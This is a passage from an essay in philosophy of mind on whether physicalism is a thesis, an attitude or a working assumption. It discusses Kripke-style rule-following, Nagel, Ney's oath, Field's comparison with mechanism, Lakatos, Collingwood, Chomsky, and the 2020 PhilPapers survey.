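Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, extends Kripke's argument to mathematics, using a device that the computer scientist Edward Stabler had described in order to refute Kripke. Electrical pulses enter one end of a wire and come out at the other. If three go in, three come out, so the device seems to compute the identity function, *f*(*n*) = *n*. Suppose, however, that it can carry at most ten pulses and that if more go in, none come out. Now consider another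 function, which Ramos-Díaz calls "quidentity":

*g*(*n*) = *n* if *n* is at most 10, and 0 otherwise.

The wire might be computing *f* and breaking down above ten, or it might be computing *g* perfectly. Physicists can explain why the pulses stop, perhaps because the copper overheats, but this doesn't settle whether the wire has malfunctioned. If people on another planet normally used *g*, they would think the wire was an excellent device. Every machine is finite, so some second function will always fit its behaviour equally well. The same holds for a brain, which can add only finitely many numbers.

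Ramos-Díaz concludes that if everything is physical, nobody follows one definite mathematical rule. Since people evidently do, physicalism is false.

Physicalists could say the wire computes *f* because it would do so under normal operation. Ramos-Díaz answers that "normal" here just means "in accordance with *f*". The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a better basis for talking about malfunction. Hearts spread through animal populations because they pumped blood, so a heart that stops is failing at its job, even though nobody designed it. Mental abilities might have functions for the same reason. But our ancestors also dealt with only finitely many cases, so their history fits more than one rule. David Lewis suggested that when several candidates fit, a word means the most natural one, and *f* is more natural than *g*, which has an arbitrary cut-off at ten. Critics may doubt that this kind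 of naturalness is physical.

Kripke's argument does not obviously help dualists, though. A soul also has only finitely many thoughts, and any image or feeling that accompanies the thought of adding could accompany the thought of a slightly different operation. Kripke himself reached the paradoxical conclusion that no fact, physical or otherwise, settles what anyone means by a word. If he was right, dualists are no better off than physicalists, and if he was wrong, we need to know what does settle meaning before we can say that it isn't physical. Ramos-Díaz relies on our certainty that we follow definite rules, but a physicalist can be equally certain of this and conclude that physical facts fix the rules in some way that nobody has yet worked out.

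### Unfinished work or evidence against?

In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the dualist John Eccles, Karl Popper called this attitude "promissory materialism". Its holders admit that nobody can yet explain thought in physical terms but promise that brain researchers will one day do so. Popper regarded this promise as a prophecy, not an argument.

Whether the promise is reasonable depends on how likely physicalists were to have succeeded by now if they were right. As with the searches for vital forces, failure is weak evidence if success was unlikely anyway. Meaning is complicated, and philosophers have been working on theories like Fodor's for only about half a century, so their failure is probably weak evidence against physicalism. But it must be some evidence if a successful reduction would have supported physicalism.

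A proof that a reduction is impossible would be far more serious than a failure to find one. For over two thousand years, mathematicians tried to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Their failures didn't settle whether it could be done, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that it can't. Kripke's argument is meant to be this kind of proof. It refutes the simplest dispositional theory but not every theory a physicalist might propose, and philosophers disagree about its premises. Most philosophers also worry less about meaning than about qualia.

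Some physicalists decided in advance that a reduction must be possible. Fodor wrote in 1987, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Tyler Burge, who denied that science establishes materialism, found that projects to fit the mind into a naturalistic picture of the world had "more in common with political or religious ideology" than with a philosophy that keeps knowledge and speculation apart. His criticism is fair to anyone who believes some such theory must be true because physicalism is, and then counts the theories as support for physicalism, but it is unfair to the theories themselves, which philosophers criticise on their merits.

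### Nagel on reason and value

The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that the failures are more than unfinished work, appealing to reason and value as well as consciousness.

Suppose you believe you are driving south in the late afternoon, then notice the sun straight ahead. You see that something is wrong, because the sun should be on your right. According to Nagel, you grasp the contradiction directly. Your trust in logic doesn't rest on the conclusion that evolution made your ancestors reliable, because you need logic to reach that conclusion. He thought a theory of nature should explain how creatures came to have this ability, and that natural selection working on physical accidents does not.

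Naturalists can accept much of this. Otto Neurath compared people who want to improve their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, because they can never put it in dry dock and start again. Similarly, we use logic to study evolution, including how we evolved to use logic. Nagel is right that biology does not *justify* logic, but biologists may still be able to explain how brains became able to use it.

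Nagel's argument about value starts from a claim that the philosopher Sharon Street defended in 2006. She argued that if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, such as that pain is bad, natural selection gives us no reason to expect our moral beliefs to match them, because it favours beliefs that help us have offspring. Street concluded that there are no such truths. Nagel was more confident of the truths than of the evolutionary account, so he concluded that the account is at best incomplete and suggested that nature may contain laws that favour the development of life and mind. Someone who accepts Street's claim but has no firm view on whether such truths exist has no reason to follow Nagel.

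Leiter and Weisberg object in *Do You Only Have a Brain?* (2012) that Nagel attacks a view few people hold. He assumes that materialists expect every science to be derivable from physics, but the only defender of this view he names is the physicist Steven Weinberg. Leiter and Weisberg agree with Nagel that the view is wrong. Biologists have not fully reduced even classical genetics to molecular genetics, and new fields such as neuroscience explain things in terms that physicists don't use.

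This is a good answer to anyone who thinks physicalism fails because psychology has not been reduced to physics, but it doesn't address the rest of Nagel's case. A physicalist who gives up on deriving psychology from physics still holds that reasoning and value depend wholly on physical facts or, like Street, denies that any values exist independently of us.

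## Is physicalism a thesis, an attitude or a working assumption?

Arguments about closure, simplicity and meaning all presuppose that physicalism is a claim that is either true or false. Some philosophers deny this and think being a physicalist is more like keeping a promise or following a rule, neither of which can be proven. If they are right, we should ask whether physicalism is a sensible policy rather than whether it can be proven.

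### An oath to follow physics

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Empirical Stance* (2002) that materialists misunderstand their own position. His evidence is that they once pictured matter as solid and acting only on contact, but when physicists accepted gravity and then electric and magnetic fields, materialists changed their account of matter rather than admit that they had been refuted.

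Van Fraassen concluded that materialism cannot be a belief about what exists, because it rules out no kind of theory. According to Spurrett's *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis*, van Fraassen thought it was an attitude of deference to whatever scientists currently say there is, together with an inclination to accept claims that the science of the day is complete. He accused materialists of "false consciousness" for mistaking this attitude for a factual thesis. He did not object to attitudes as such, and regarded his own empiricism as one.

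In *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008), Alyssa Ney accepts the accusation and uses it to defend physicalism. She describes physicalism as an oath "to go in my ontology everywhere and only where physics leads me" (quoted in Buhler). Hempel's dilemma is a problem for anyone who says that everything is physical, because that claim seems to be either false or empty, but an oath is neither.

The oath requires physicalists to believe in whatever physicists currently posit and in nothing else. The second part is strict, since many physicalists, as Ney's *Physicalism, Not Scientism* notes, accept things that physicists never mention, as long as the physical facts necessitate them. It lists her 2008 paper among those that take the harder line that physicalists should deny the existence of anything they cannot identify with something physical. Someone who took the oath in that spirit would have to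 identify the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit with something physicists describe, or deny that it exists.

Buhler mentions a precedent, a club of scientists around Helmholtz who reportedly promised to explain organisms by physical and chemical forces alone. In 1842 Emil du Bois-Reymond, a fellow student of Helmholtz, wrote in a letter that he and Ernst Brücke had sworn to uphold this principle. But they did so because they thought it was true. Unlike Ney's oath, their principle could have been shown to be false, for example by a soul that moved a muscle.

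In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar objects that a person can be a physicalist without having Ney's attitude, and can have the attitude without being a physicalist. Democritus and Lucretius are standard examples of physicalists, but they could not have promised to follow physics, because there were no physicists yet. Redefining the attitude as loyalty to a physical theory, whoever holds it, could cover them, but resolving to accept whatever a particular theory posits is hard to distinguish from believing the theory. We would also have to say which theory a physicalist should be loyal to, and Hempel's dilemma would return.

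For the other half of the objection, Stoljar uses a case from Ney in which physicists in the year 3000 have had to add irreducible mental entities to their theory. People who keep the oath would then believe in basic minds, and it seems wrong to call them physicalists. Ney replies that we could still criticise these people, since others with a different attitude might have reached the right ontology sooner. She adds that even if physicalists and dualists ended up with the same ontology, their attitudes would have differed.

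Stoljar replies that neither answer addresses his point, and he seems to be right. The travellers made different promises, but both are in Vienna. If someone in the year 3000 believes that minds are among the basic ingredients of the world, it doesn't matter how she came to believe it.

It is also unclear why anyone should take the oath. In *What is a philosophical stance?*, Boucher defends the view that stances are ways of seeing the world that we justify by their practical benefits. Such benefits may be enough to justify a promise to exercise, but Ney's oath is a promise about what to believe. A promise to take only the medicines your doctor prescribes is neither true nor false, but it is sensible only if the doctor seldom leaves out one you need. Similarly, a promise to believe only in what physicists posit is sensible only if they leave out few things that exist. That condition is a claim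 about the world, and it is close to the thesis that the oath was supposed to replace.

Buhler thinks physicalists' confidence comes more from temperament than from argument. He borrows a distinction from Thomas Nagel, who contrasted people who long to live in harmony with the universe, such as Plato, with people who are content to live in it, such as Hume. Papineau denies that his own position is an unreasoned commitment, arguing that naturalists' views follow scientific opinion about which causes can have physical effects. Both could be partly right. Temperament may explain why one person finds physicalism attractive and another finds it bleak, but it does not explain why so many physiologists stopped believing in vital forces within a few decades, since their temperaments are unlikely to have changed that fast.

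### A hypothesis like mechanism

The philosopher Hartry Field thought that physicalists hold a thesis, but one that works differently from "copper conducts electricity". He explained the difference in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972), a paper about the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth. Field objected that the definition relied in effect on a list of which words stand for which things, without explaining how a word comes to stand for anything.

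Field compared this to chemistry. Nineteenth-century chemists knew that a sodium atom combines with one chlorine atom and a calcium atom with two. They could have defined this combining power, which they called valence, by listing every element with its number. But the list would not have explained valence physically. Scientists kept looking for a physical explanation and eventually found it in the arrangement of electrons. Field thought physicalists should look for the same kind of explanation of how words refer to things.

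He expected them to find one because he regarded physicalism as a high-level empirical hypothesis, the kind that a few experiments cannot force people to give up. His example was mechanism, the doctrine that mechanical facts can explain all facts. Mechanical facts are roughly the positions and motions of pieces of matter and the forces between them.

In the mid-nineteenth century, mechanism was a reasonable belief. Physicists had explained the tides, the planets and sound in mechanical terms, and were starting to explain heat as the motion of molecules. Then, in the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields implied that waves in these fields travel at the speed of light, and he concluded that light consists of such waves. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves in the laboratory in the late 1880s.

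These results did not refute mechanism by themselves, because the waves might have been vibrations in a material that filled all space, which physicists called the ether. Maxwell himself had worked with a mechanical model in which space was full of spinning cells with tiny wheels between them. But nobody could describe a believable ether. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, as waves in a solid can. The speed of such a wave in a solid is

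*v* = √(*G*/ρ),

where *G* is the solid's stiffness, measured by its resistance to being twisted out of shape, and ρ is its density. In steel, *v* is about 3,200 metres per second. Light is about 94,000 times as fast, so for its density the ether would have to be about 94,000<sup>2</sup>, or roughly nine billion, times as stiff as steel. Yet the planets move through it without slowing down.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether and found none. Einstein called the ether superfluous in 1905, and physicists came to treat fields as basic.

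Field learned from this that people give up a hypothesis of this kind only when they have a well-accepted theory of phenomena it can't accommodate and a long record of failed attempts to accommodate them. He thought physicists had been justified in accepting mechanism until then, and that we should likewise accept physicalism until we have convincing evidence that it leaves something out. The only way to find such evidence is to keep trying to explain things in physical terms and keep failing. On this view, a physicalist who works hard at explaining meaning is also doing what it would take to discover that physicalism is false.

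Field's account describes a working assumption better than the oath does, because it allows the assumption to turn out to be wrong. It also shows that justification falls far short of proof, since the mechanists were justified but mistaken. Field does not say how many failures would be enough to abandon physicalism. Abandoning mechanism took about forty years, even with a rival as superb as Maxwell's theory of fields, and nobody has a comparable theory of souls.

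The comparison is weaker in another respect. Field described physicalism as the heir of mechanism, because physicalists accept facts about fields as basic along with mechanical ones. This looks like the pattern van Fraassen complained about. *From Physics to Physicalism* (Loewer 2001) quotes Hilary Putnam's remark that materialism is appealing because it claims to be "natural metaphysics within the bounds of science". Materialists who want to stay within those bounds have to change their view whenever the science changes. Mechanism could fail because mechanists had said what the basic facts were. If physicalists let the basic facts be whatever physicists end up accepting as basic, their view cannot fail in the same way.

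Spurrett replies to van Fraassen that past changes in physics are consistent with materialism, as long as we characterise it properly. An argument he made earlier with Papineau suggests one way to do so. The argument, which Montero and Papineau defend, relies on physiologists' failed searches for mental causes. Someone who understands materialism as the view that there are no basic minds can say that it never had to change, and that van Fraassen saw changes only in beliefs about matter. Gravity, fields and curved space surprised materialists, but none of them is a mind.

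Physicalism in this form is a thesis, and the physicists of the year 3000 would have refuted it. Like other versions that concern only minds, it does not rule out vital forces. Spurrett's answer also shows that physicalism can escape Hempel's dilemma and still be true or false. Gyenis tries to show this in a different way, with his claim about what theories can distinguish.

### A research programme

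The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos introduced the idea of a research programme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's way of separating science from non-science. Lakatos thought that when a prediction fails, scientists keep a *hard core* of claims they have agreed not to question and adjust a *protective belt* of other assumptions around it. Le Verrier protected Newton's laws in this way when he successfully predicted an unseen planet. Lakatos called a programme progressive as long as such adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating when its members only explain away failures after the event.

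Prelević (2017) argues in *Hempel's Dilemma and Research Programmes* that physicalism is a programme of this kind and that this account is better than the attitude view. A programme lasts through changes of theory, so physicalists do not have to choose between today's physics and tomorrow's. The account also explains how people can have good reasons to change sides, since they may leave one research programme for another that is making more progress. Frank Jackson, who devised the best-known argument from qualia against physicalism, later became a physicalist, which on the attitude view would look like a change of loyalty.

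Prelević adds that the account explains why physicalists work on such different things at the same time. One may study nerve cells while another tries to define "physical" and a third tries to explain how words refer to things. All three could have taken the same oath, but that would not explain how their work is connected.

Guy Dove makes a related proposal in *Redefining Physicalism* (2018). He thinks that appealing to an ideal physics cannot rescue the usual definitions, and redefines physicalism as a programme, shared by physicists, psychologists, brain scientists and philosophers, for explaining the mental in terms of the physical. This fairly describes much current work. But someone could join the programme without any view about numbers, vital forces or gods, so it is much narrower than the claim that everything is physical.

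The main difficulty for both proposals is that a hard core consists of claims, which are true or false even if, as Lakatos describes, scientists decide not to question them for the time being. Newton's laws were the hard core of a very successful programme, and they turned out to be only approximately true. If the hard core of physicalism is that everything depends on the physical, we can still ask whether everything does. Prelević has explained how physicalists treat their thesis, but he hasn't shown that they don't have one.

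Lakatos's standards are also hard to apply to physicalism, because he held that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, which may recover. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists then measured chlorine's as about 35.5. Prout's supporters spent much of the century blaming impure samples, and they looked foolish until about 1913, when scientists discovered that elements come in varieties called isotopes. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Both a dualist and a physicalist who has not yet explained meaning can hope for a similar recovery.

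It is also unclear which programme deserves credit for a success. Physicalists count Eccles's work on chemical signals between nerve cells as progress for physicalism, although he was a dualist.

### A rule of inquiry

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood offered a more radical way of taking such principles out of dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) explains his view. On this view, a statement that answers a question is true or false. For example, "That is a clothes line" answers "What is that thing for?" But the question arises only for someone who presupposes that the thing is *for* something, and Collingwood held that a presupposition raises questions whether or not it is true.

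Collingwood distinguished relative presuppositions from absolute ones, which he held are neither true nor false. A doctor who prescribes aspirin to make a patient sweat presupposes that aspirin causes sweating. This presupposition is relative, and researchers could find that it is false. The doctor also presupposes that a cause is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect. This presupposition is absolute. No experiment could overturn it, because a person who gave it up would no longer be practising medicine.

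Collingwood used the idea to answer a problem from David Hume. Hume had pointed out that when we expect the sun to rise tomorrow, we rely on the principle that nature is uniform, which we cannot justify. Collingwood replied that the uniformity of nature is an absolute presupposition of empirical science, and that to ask whether it is true, or what evidence there is for it, is to ask "a nonsense question".

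If causal closure is a presupposition of this kind, asking for a proof of it would be nonsense. D'Oro, Giladi and Papazoglou, in *Non-reductivism and the Metaphilosophy of Mind*, describe a similar position in a tradition running from Immanuel Kant through Collingwood. Its defenders accept that explanations in physics are complete, provided that we regard closure as "a presupposition or heuristic principle of the scientific investigation of nature". On this view, physicists assume that nature is lawlike rather than discovering it by experience, and "nature" is the name for whatever they study on that assumption.

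Historians approach people differently. During the Black Death, some people rubbed chicken skin on their swollen lymph nodes. To explain the plague, scientists have to assume that the same bacillus caused it then as now. To explain what the people did, historians have to find out what they believed, and modern medicine is no help with that. D'Oro and colleagues also contrast a believer who kneels at an altar with a sunflower that turns towards the sun. We explain the sunflower's movement by a law and the believer's by her reasons for kneeling. D'Oro's *The touch of King Midas* discusses Collingwood's view that scientists can explain only events, and that actions are the subject matter of history. On this view, studying an action by the methods of natural science turns it into an event, just as King Midas turned everything he touched into gold.

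Collingwood thought that explanations conflict only if they answer the same question. He imagined a car that stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist says that it stopped because the top of a hill is farther from the centre of the Earth than the bottom, so the car needs more power to climb. A mechanic holds up a loose cable and says that the engine is running on three cylinders. Both are right, but the driver wants an answer he can act on, and only the mechanic gives him one.

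Suppose the woman who raises her arm is voting. "Why did her arm go up?" is a question about muscles and nerves, while "Why did she raise it?" is a question about her reasons, and the answer is that she supports the motion. The two answers don't give rival causes, so her movement isn't overdetermined, and we don't need to identify her reasons with anything in her brain. The causal argument for physicalism therefore fails, even though we keep closure as a rule.

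Sebastian Gardner argued in 2007 that this position is unstable. If nature and mind differ only in the methods used to study them, the natural sciences may still be the ones that describe things as they really are, and naturalists have lost nothing. If there is no reality apart from our methods, the position is full idealism, which its defenders wanted to avoid. D'Oro and colleagues answer that nobody can explain anything without some presuppositions, so comparing what our methods reveal with a reality apart from all methods may be an illusion. They say only that this "may" provide a way between the two alternatives.

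Others fear that if presuppositions are neither true nor false, anyone can adopt whichever ones they like. D'Oro (2018), in *Why epistemic pluralism does not entail relativism*, calls this fear "philosophical scaremongering". Pluralists can say that historians and physicists ask different questions and have different standards for answering them, without saying that all answers are equally good.

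The view faces a more specific problem with closure, because people have done good physiology while doubting it. By Collingwood's test, a presupposition is absolute only if questioning it would undermine the inquiry. Driesch questioned closure, and this did not make his experiments on sea urchins any worse. Closure looks more like the doctor's belief about aspirin, which guides the work but could turn out to be false.

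Scholars also disagree about what Collingwood meant. Some passages in the *Essay* present absolute presuppositions as the logical foundations of a kind of inquiry, while others present them as what particular people took for granted at a particular time. On the historical reading, closure may well be a presupposition of neuroscientists today. But it became one only after a century of research by physiologists into how nerves work, so it was first an answer to a question.

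Treating closure as a rule does not settle the dispute with a dualist such as Descartes, who said that souls move matter. He and a modern physiologist give different answers to the same question, why an arm went up, so by Collingwood's own principle they disagree. D'Oro and colleagues say that they have left this kind of dualism aside.

### Ordinary science under another name

Noam Chomsky complains that arguing for physicalism is either ordinary science or an inquiry without a clear method. He also has a historical reason for thinking that there is no definite thesis to argue about. Descartes could state a mind-body problem because he had a theory of body, which held that bodies act only by contact. Newton's theory of gravity showed that even planets and stones act on each other without contact. According to Chomsky, Newton got rid of the machine and left the ghost in it alone, contrary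 to the usual claim that science got rid of the ghost. Since then, he argues, "physical" has meant little more than whatever scientists have come to understand.

Chomsky's favourite comparison is with chemistry. Field used valence to show how physicalists expect physics to explain everything else. Physicists did eventually explain valence, but only after replacing nineteenth-century physics with quantum mechanics, while the chemists' results stayed much as they were. Chomsky thinks the study of the mind may go the same way. If so, nobody can say in advance whether minds will turn out to be "physical", and he sees no reason why anyone should want to.

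Stoljar illustrates his reply, that philosophers of mind are asking about the limits of scientific inquiry, with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams held that any scientific inquiry will produce an objective description of the world. If experience has no place in such a description, scientists cannot explain it, and a philosopher can argue for this without doing experiments. Stoljar still agrees with Chomsky that the phrase "metaphysics of mind" is misleading.

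Stoljar's reply is less help to Papineau or Melnyk, who argue for physicalism rather than simply assuming it. They could accept Chomsky's description and ignore the complaint. If arguing for physicalism is part of science, it has to rely on evidence, as they say it does, and only the name is wrong. Chomsky's other charge, that "physical" no longer means anything definite, is more serious because it raises the same problem as Hempel's dilemma.

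### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the best evidence about how many philosophers are physicalists. The 56.5 percent that Papineau cites comes from their first survey, in November 2009. For the second, in October and November 2020, they wrote to 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. PhilPapers describes the 2020 survey as its most recent.

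Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it or give some other answer. On three of the questions that bear on physicalism, they answered as follows:

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism, 51.9% | Non-physicalism, 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Philosophical method | Naturalism, 50.2% | Non-naturalism, 31.1% | 19.1% |
| Abstract objects | Nominalism, 41.9% | Platonism (they exist), 38.4% | 19.7% |

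About three quarters of the non-physicalists were dualists and the rest were panpsychists, according to *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), a post by a non-physicalist on the blog Conscience and Consciousness.

The 51.9 percent figure is lower than the 2009 figure, but Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the two directly. The first survey covered only 99 departments, and its published percentages included people who skipped a question. The new one covered many more departments and excluded those people.

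It is also uncertain whether physicalists are a majority. Even with a random sample, the true figure could easily be two percentage points higher or lower, and this sample was not random, because people chose whether to reply. If only 40 percent of those who did not reply are physicalists, the figure for the whole group is about 43 percent. Bourget and Chalmers discuss this kind of bias and how to correct for it.

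The survey asked only about the mind. A philosopher who thinks pain is a brain process and numbers exist outside space and time could answer "physicalism" to the first question and "Platonism" to the last. So fewer than 51.9 percent may believe that everything is physical or depends wholly on the physical. The question also did not distinguish people who think the evidence supports physicalism from those who take it for granted in their work. Ney says in *The Fundamentality of Physics* that some form of physicalism is the working assumption of much scientific research.

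Agreement among experts can be good evidence. Most of us believe that the Sun is a star because astronomers agree that it is. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows when agreement counts. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people each choose between two answers, and that each has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

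Σ<sub>k > n/2</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people from *n*. If *p* is only 0.51, a majority of 1,001 people is right about 74 percent of the time. But suppose that the 1,001 are students who each repeat the opinion of one of eleven teachers, with about the same number of students for each teacher. There are then only eleven independent opinions, and the majority is right about 53 percent of the time. If *p* is 0.49, more people make things worse, and the majority of 1,001 independent people is right only 26 percent of the time.

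Philosophers read the same books and learn from one another, so their views are far from independent. We also cannot check how often they are right about questions like this one, the way we can check astronomers' predictions of eclipses. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

Stoljar describes an "overwhelmingly physicalist" culture in which people ask less of an argument for physicalism. This is another reason why philosophers' opinions may not be independent of one another. A survey in which nearly a third of philosophers reject physicalism about the mind suggests that "overwhelmingly" is too strong, at least for philosophers, but this kind of bias can exist without a large majority. A physicalist can test for it by asking whether she would accept an equally good argument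 for dualism.

The survey does show that neither physicalism nor its denial is an eccentric view. Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers often appeal to what their colleagues believe when deciding which views to take seriously. By that standard, physicalists and dualists can't dismiss each other's views as outdated or merely fashionable.
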